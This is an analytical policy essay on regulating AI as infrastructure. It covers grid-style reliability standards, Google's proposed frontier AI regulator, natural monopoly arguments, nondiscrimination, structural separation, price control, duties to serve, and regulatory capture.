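In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The American grid's reliability standards were voluntary at the time, and Congress made them compulsory in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, writes the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back, and it can order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem. NERC and its regional partners check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The commission reviews the fines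 and can enforce the standards itself.

This system depends on measurement. American grids are meant to run very close to 60 hertz, so engineers can tell that demand is exceeding supply when the frequency falls. The companies that balance the grid must hold enough reserve to cover the largest possible single loss, such as the failure of a big power station, and must generally restore the balance within 15 minutes of such a loss. An auditor can check their records to see whether they complied.

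A comparable standard for AI would need measurements of at least four things:

- How often a model answers requests within an agreed time, and how fast it recovers after a failure.
- How well it performs each essential task, before and after every update.
- Which essential services depend on it.
- How much of that work other models could take over at short notice.

Cloud companies already measure the first. The second would need a separate test for each use, because an update could make a model better at writing software and worse at spotting fraud. The third requires customers to report what they use. Regulators could collect this information without solving any scientific problem, though suppliers and customers would have to disclose things they now keep private.

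Backup capacity is the hardest to measure. AI models are not interchangeable in the way that electricity from two power stations is. A substitute model may respond differently to the same instructions, and a bank that blocks every payment with a risk score above 80 cannot assume that another model's 80 means the same thing. If a leading developer's service failed, its customers would also all turn to the same few rivals at once, and those rivals may have too few spare chips to serve them.

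The payments company Form3 runs its service on several clouds at the same time, so one cloud can fail without stopping payments. This works because the same software should produce the same result on each cloud. The approach is harder to apply to AI models, because a bank running two different models would sometimes get different answers and would need a rule for choosing between them.

An advantage of the differences between models is that an unrelated backup is less likely to make the same mistake on the same day, while a faulty update would reach both copies of one model even if they ran in different clouds. A bank could keep a second model ready, test it regularly on real payments and set its thresholds separately. So an AI reliability standard is possible, but it would have to require testing the backup for each essential use, because adding up the industry's spare computing power would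 not be enough.

### Google's proposal for a frontier AI regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) and lists NERC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) among the precedents. FINRA oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both are private, industry-funded bodies that write binding rules, which a government agency can veto.

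FARO would have the same basic form. A federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department would oversee it, and FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Companies that had developed a frontier model would become members. Google would first define frontier models by a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, then switch to testing whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

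Before releasing a significantly new frontier model, a company would have to attest that it had followed its published safety framework and run suitable tests. Auditors would check each year whether the company had followed its framework and send confidential reports to FARO. As technical standards developed, auditors could move on to testing the models themselves.

These rules resemble financial regulation more than electricity regulation. FARO would supervise the conduct of member firms, much as FINRA does, whereas NERC mainly works to keep a shared system running. The host's summary of a July episode of the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Walker, 2026) also compares FARO to FINRA. Google wants companies to have plans for critical incidents, but it proposes no limit on outages, no reserve capacity and no notice period before a developer withdraws a model.

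FARO would therefore do little for the three banks unless their problem involved a dangerous frontier capability. Google would leave widely used, less capable AI to existing law, with some amendments. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division lets Google help define which problems deserve a special regulator. The objection has some force here because the failure of a model too weak to help build a weapon could still stop payments at several banks.

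Other proposals also borrow from financial regulation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same model (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). OpenAI confirmed in September that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

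The companies' version may lack the legal authority that is essential to the model. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the three companies plan to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without a law behind it, the body could set useful standards for its members but could not compel a developer that refused to join. The American grid also had voluntary standards before the 2003 blackout.

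### Duties on the organisations that use AI

In the Carnegie Endowment's December 2026 paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton and colleagues consider resilience from the user's side, focusing on power companies, water utilities and other infrastructure operators that build AI into their core work. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper urges governments and businesses to start applying established methods for introducing risky technology before AI becomes too expensive to remove or repair.

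They are partly concerned about physical consequences. They write that a model's failure at a bank might produce a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI control system at a utility might cut off power or water. The harm from a bank failure could be greater if many banks share the model, but the contrast still shows why operators need duties of their own. A developer selling a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has connected it to a pump, and only the customer can decide whether the pump should have a manual control.

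The paper also predicts that AI will replace some of the workers who could step in when it fails. British rules for cloud suppliers do not address the loss of these workers. Even if a supplier restores its service within the agreed time, a water company can be in trouble during the outage if nobody there remembers how to run the plant by hand.

The banks' limited knowledge of the AI they buy suggests that operators cannot do all of this alone. A water company can train its staff and test a model before installing it. But it needs the developer to announce every significant change in advance, so that it knows when it must test again, and to keep the old version running until the tests are done.

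## Duties on access, price and ownership

Resilience rules can make a supplier keep its service running, but they don't make it accept a customer or charge a fair price, as utility law can. The usual economic justification for utility law is natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more.

### The natural monopoly test

Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every way of splitting Q between two firms that produce q1 and q2,

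C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2)

AI seems to pass this test. Training a model costs the same whether it answers one question or a billion, and a second developer has to pay for training again.

Suppose, for illustration, that training costs 5 and serving all users costs 5, so one developer can supply the market for 10. A second developer adds another 5 for training, which raises the total by half. If use grows until serving costs 50, the second developer raises the total from 55 to 60, or by 9 percent. The market is a natural monopoly in both cases, but in the second, duplicate training adds so little to the total that competition could easily be worth the extra cost.

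Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use this comparison against Narechania and Sitaraman. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train and suggest that serving ChatGPT's users costs something like $5 billion. On those figures, a second developer would add about 17 percent to total costs. This shows that duplication is affordable, a weaker claim than the one in their title. AI would fail the formal test for natural monopoly only if costs rose as one firm grew. Their example is a ping-pong ball factory at full capacity, where a newcomer may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first owner could.

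The $1 billion figure also leaves out most research spending. Goldstein and Salib say that frontier companies put all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. Much of this spending isn't duplication, because the companies try different ideas, but a newcomer that wants to lead needs similar sums.

Data could also produce a monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the first popular application uses its users' data to improve, which attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, so good practice problems matter more than a large number of users. They concede that user data could become important again if models learn jobs such as an electrician's by guiding people through real work.

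### How concentrated each layer is

Narechania and Sitaraman argue for regulating in advance, even if the market isn't a strict natural monopoly. They say a few firms control the lower layers of the AI stack, and that this structure changes slowly even though the technology changes fast. If regulators wait, the companies may become powerful enough to block any rules.

They also think antitrust law would act too late, because courts decide one case at a time after the harm has happened. In a 2009 case, AT&T's rivals complained that it charged them high wholesale prices for internet lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to put them on an equal footing. A cloud company could try the same with a start-up whose models compete with its own.

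The claim of stability has held up well for the cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman's 2024 article ranks Amazon first, Microsoft second and Google third, and the order is the same in newer revenue figures. Customers who switch providers pay fees to take their data out and have to retrain staff. Some businesses have said they wouldn't switch even for a 20 percent discount.

The claim is weaker for models. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 40 percent of all revenue from API access to models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. The market is concentrated, since these three firms receive 88 percent of the revenue, but the estimates leave out companies that run downloaded models themselves.

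But the leading AI companies keep overtaking one another. Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could plausibly claim to have had the best model at some point in two or three years. Prices have fallen too. In 2025 OpenAI launched o3 at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text), and then the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25.

Cheaper open-weight models follow closely behind the leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending just over $5 million on the training run for its V3 model. V3 beat GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so it would fall to an eighth in two years. They point out that railway monopolies would have done much less harm if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

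Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further, arguing that open-weight models have reached the frontier and turned models into a commodity. This is an overstatement, because as of December 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the frontier, and many customers pay to use the models that are ahead.

Narechania and Sitaraman call open models an imperfect substitute for competition. Some come with restrictions, such as Meta's requirement that applications with more than 700 million users get its approval. A company that downloads a model still depends on chips and cloud services, often from a firm that sells a rival model. Large companies can also use open software to strengthen their own position, as Google did with Android. Narechania and Sitaraman also warned that open models might quickly fall behind. That hasn't happened, but their point about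 chips and cloud services still holds.

The followers' progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to cost. Some of it may depend on distillation, and the White House is trying to stop foreign companies from distilling American models. If that effort succeeds, the leaders' models will be more secure and will face less competition.

The two sides partly agree about market concentration. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough, called the model layer "more competitive" than chips and cloud. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated than models. The case for utility rules is therefore strongest for the cloud.

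### Nondiscrimination

Calling a business a utility doesn't determine which duties it should have. In *Public Utility for What?*, Cohen complains that scholars use the term for a type of resource, a type of regulation, or both, which leaves it unclear what the rules should require of generative AI.

Nondiscrimination is the oldest of the main options. Railways gave big shippers such as Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50 percent while farmers paid the full price, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*. Regulators responded by making railways publish their rates and keep standardised accounts. Shippers could then see what others were supposed to pay, and secret discounts became violations.

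The closest AI equivalent is a cloud company that favours its own model when chips are scarce. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, and its own model team and an independent developer each want 80,000. Without a rule, it can give its own team all 80,000 and leave the developer 20,000. Under a nondiscrimination rule, it would have to follow a published method, such as an equal split of 50,000 each, and keep records that a regulator could check.

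It is hard to decide which customers are similar. A cloud company can reasonably offer better terms to a customer that commits for three years than to one that wants a month. But it could also write the terms so that only its own team qualifies. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that these rules are hard to police, partly because a start-up may be afraid to report the company it depends on.

Other proposals apply the principle to models. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, describe how model developers can pick winners among the start-ups that buy from them, and give one case study, which shows that this can happen but not how often. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would forbid developers to throttle competitors through unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality.

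*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a narrower version that would require equal service quality, openness about which model handles a request, and fair terms for similar buyers. These rules would apply only to a company shown by evidence to be a gatekeeper, meaning that its customers rely on it and it has both a reason and the ability to favour its own products. This suits the model layer because a regulator could act against one harmful relationship without first proving that the whole market is a monopoly.

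### Structural separation

A simpler way to stop a company from favouring its own business is to forbid it to own businesses that compete with its customers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying goods, with one exception, from companies in which they had a stake. A railway that didn't own a coal mine had no reason to delay coal from other companies' mines.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest separating the cloud from models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would then sell computing power but not AI models. Separation would be easier to enforce than a nondiscrimination rule, because a regulator only has to establish which businesses a company owns. A separated cloud company could still favor one customer over another, so separation might need a nondiscrimination rule too.

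A rule as strict as the Hepburn Act would also affect large technology companies' investments in AI developers. Grogan reports that Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic was reportedly worth $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon would have to sell its stake or stop serving Anthropic. Either choice would make Anthropic more independent, but future start-ups could lose some of their richest investors.

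Separation can also prevent useful competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google, by developing its own AI chips, became a challenger in a market that Nvidia had nearly monopolised. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that joining chips and cloud might have benefits and say that regulators could leave those two layers together for now.

Congress might find it easier to require separation after a financial crisis. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI" if the investment boom collapses. The original Glass-Steagall Act separated ordinary banking from investment banking in 1933, after the Wall Street crash.

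### Interoperability

Telephone regulators made it easier for customers to switch companies. They required companies to connect calls to one another's networks, so a new company's customers could reach everyone from the first day. Later they required companies to let customers keep their phone numbers when they switched.

A common API would let a developer send the same request to OpenAI, Google or a newcomer without rewriting its software. Cloud companies could adopt shared standards so that a customer could train a model on one cloud and run it on another. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that business customers who build on models' APIs complain of high switching costs, which suggests interoperability rules would help.

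Common standards would help customers switch AI models less than number portability helped them switch phone networks. A phone number works the same way on any network, but a different model may answer the same request differently, so a customer who switches has to test again. Common standards are most useful for moving data and software between clouds, where a program should give the same result before and after the move.

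Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model while each keeps its own data. This would spread the benefit of user data, but the competitors would have less reason to improve the model and would all share its faults.

### Price control

American electricity companies accept a duty to serve and regulated prices in exchange for a monopoly in their territory, as Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* explains. The regulator works out how much revenue a company may collect in a year:

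revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × asset value

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its expected life. The allowed return pays the people who financed it. Suppose a cloud company has operating costs of $3 billion, new assets worth $10 billion and an allowed return of 9 percent. Its revenue in the first year depends heavily on how long the regulator expects the assets to last:

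| $ billion | 20-year life | 5-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Depreciation | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Return on assets | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Allowed revenue | 4.4 | 5.9 |

The shorter life raises customers' bills by about a third. Misjudging the life of a power line by a few years hardly matters, but AI chips age much faster. Analysts estimated that Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, was three times as fast as its 2020 chip.

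If the regulator assumes 20 years and the chips are obsolete after five, the company still has $7.5 billion to recover. Either customers keep paying for obsolete chips or investors take the loss. If the regulator assumes five years and the chips last ten, today's customers pay too much and later ones too little. The company knows more about its chips than the regulator does, and would gain from claiming a short life. It would also have a reason to buy more chips than it needed, because it would earn a return on them under the formula.

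Competition can also keep a regulated company from collecting the revenue the formula allows, if a rival with newer chips undercuts the regulated price. Electricity regulators avoid this by keeping rivals out, but that would do more harm than good in a market where newcomers bring prices down.

Models are even harder to price, because the product changes every few months. A regulator could cap the price of a million tokens, but a developer could respond by offering a weaker model or one that uses more tokens for each answer. Goldstein and Salib say it would be "a disaster" for government to direct AI innovation by setting quality standards or choosing a firm that promises to meet them. They want many companies to make large bets, because even leading experts disagree about which research will work.

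This is a convincing objection to treating a developer like an electricity company. It is a much weaker objection to nondiscrimination rules, which let companies compete and set their own prices as long as they treat similar customers alike.

Public ownership could restrain prices without a pricing formula. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a publicly run cloud that would compete with private ones and draw customers away from any company that charged too much. They also suggest cooperatives, in which users own the service and share its profits. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-funded developer could keep up at the frontier, because chips are scarce and pay offers to top engineers are rumoured to reach $100 million. Their doubt applies less to a public cloud for universities and small companies, because it could be useful without leading the field, though it would still need chips.

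### Serving everyone and refusing dangerous uses

A duty to serve limits a supplier's freedom to turn customers away, which AI developers sometimes have good reasons to do. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

A traditional duty to serve would probably have allowed the pause. A common carrier has to accept everyone who reasonably asks for the service it offers to the public, but it doesn't have to launch a new one. But a law that entitled customers to each new model as soon as it was ready would have required Anthropic to either release models with filters it considered inadequate or ask a regulator for an exemption.

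A limited release would be harder to judge. Suppose a developer gives a new model to ten cybersecurity companies and refuses an eleventh that has the same safeguards. The eleventh could fairly complain of discrimination, especially if it competed with the developer's own products. A regulator could ask the developer to publish its safety criteria and apply them to its own commercial teams. If the developer sold products based on the model while calling it too dangerous for its rivals, it would need to justify the difference in treatment.

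If a developer suspended a dangerous model that customers already used, the regulator could require it to justify the decision afterwards.

Some people would go further and say that a supplier of infrastructure should not choose among lawful users at all. They think legislators should decide what people may do with AI, and that a company with its own list of forbidden uses is making law without being elected. Grogan says the American government took a similar position about its own use of AI. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded the company from government contracts, and officials said that companies' usage policies would not control national security work. Grogan sees open-weight models as the government's solution, because no supplier can withdraw a model that the government already holds.

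Utility law has always let suppliers refuse some lawful customers. Narechania and Sitaraman say most platforms had to be open to all comers "with limited exceptions". A railway can refuse badly packed explosives even if the shipper owns them legally. Banks have to check who their customers are, and can turn away someone who won't explain where the money came from.

Banking is the better comparison for AI. A request to find flaws in software may come from the company that wrote it or from a criminal, and the wording can be identical. If developers had to serve every lawful user, they could not tell the two apart until after the attack. A duty to serve customers who pass reasonable checks would allow refusals while still protecting a start-up from a supplier that only wanted to get rid of it.

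A developer shouldn't have the final say on which checks are reasonable when the customer is a competitor. An independent regulator could hear appeals, with technical staff who can examine dangerous requests in private. Even a justified refusal may only delay the customer, who might be able to download an open-weight model with similar abilities some months later.

### Regulatory capture and slower entry

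A regulator that works closely with a few companies may start to serve their interests, a problem critics call regulatory capture. The R Street Institute argues that established AI companies often write the rules meant to restrain them, because lawmakers lack expertise and turn to the companies for help. The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to create their own standards body shows that the worry is realistic.

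Sitaraman answers that benefits to business don't prove capture, because helping companies was one of utility law's aims. This is a fair reply to people who treat every rule a company likes as evidence of capture, but it doesn't explain how to stop a company from bending the rules in its favour. Publishing prices and giving start-ups a right to complain would help, since rivals have a strong motive to notice favours.

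The other common objection is that regulation keeps new companies out, because a large firm can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a start-up. Sitaraman replies that monopolies also keep newcomers out. He and Narechania cite the internet, where rules that kept network owners from controlling applications helped a huge number of new businesses grow. They concede that a badly aimed rule could become a barrier to entry.

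The internet example supports duties on a few large suppliers whose customers are start-ups, but it gives much less support to rules for every model developer. Legislators could exempt small developers and apply nondiscrimination rules only to companies that others can't easily avoid using.

Regulation can also remain in place after the natural monopoly that justified it has gone. Goldstein and Salib quote an economics textbook that warns this often happens, and describes how lorries eroded the railways' advantages from the 1920s. A law for AI could require the regulator to check every two or three years whether customers still depend on each regulated company, and to stop regulating it if they don't.
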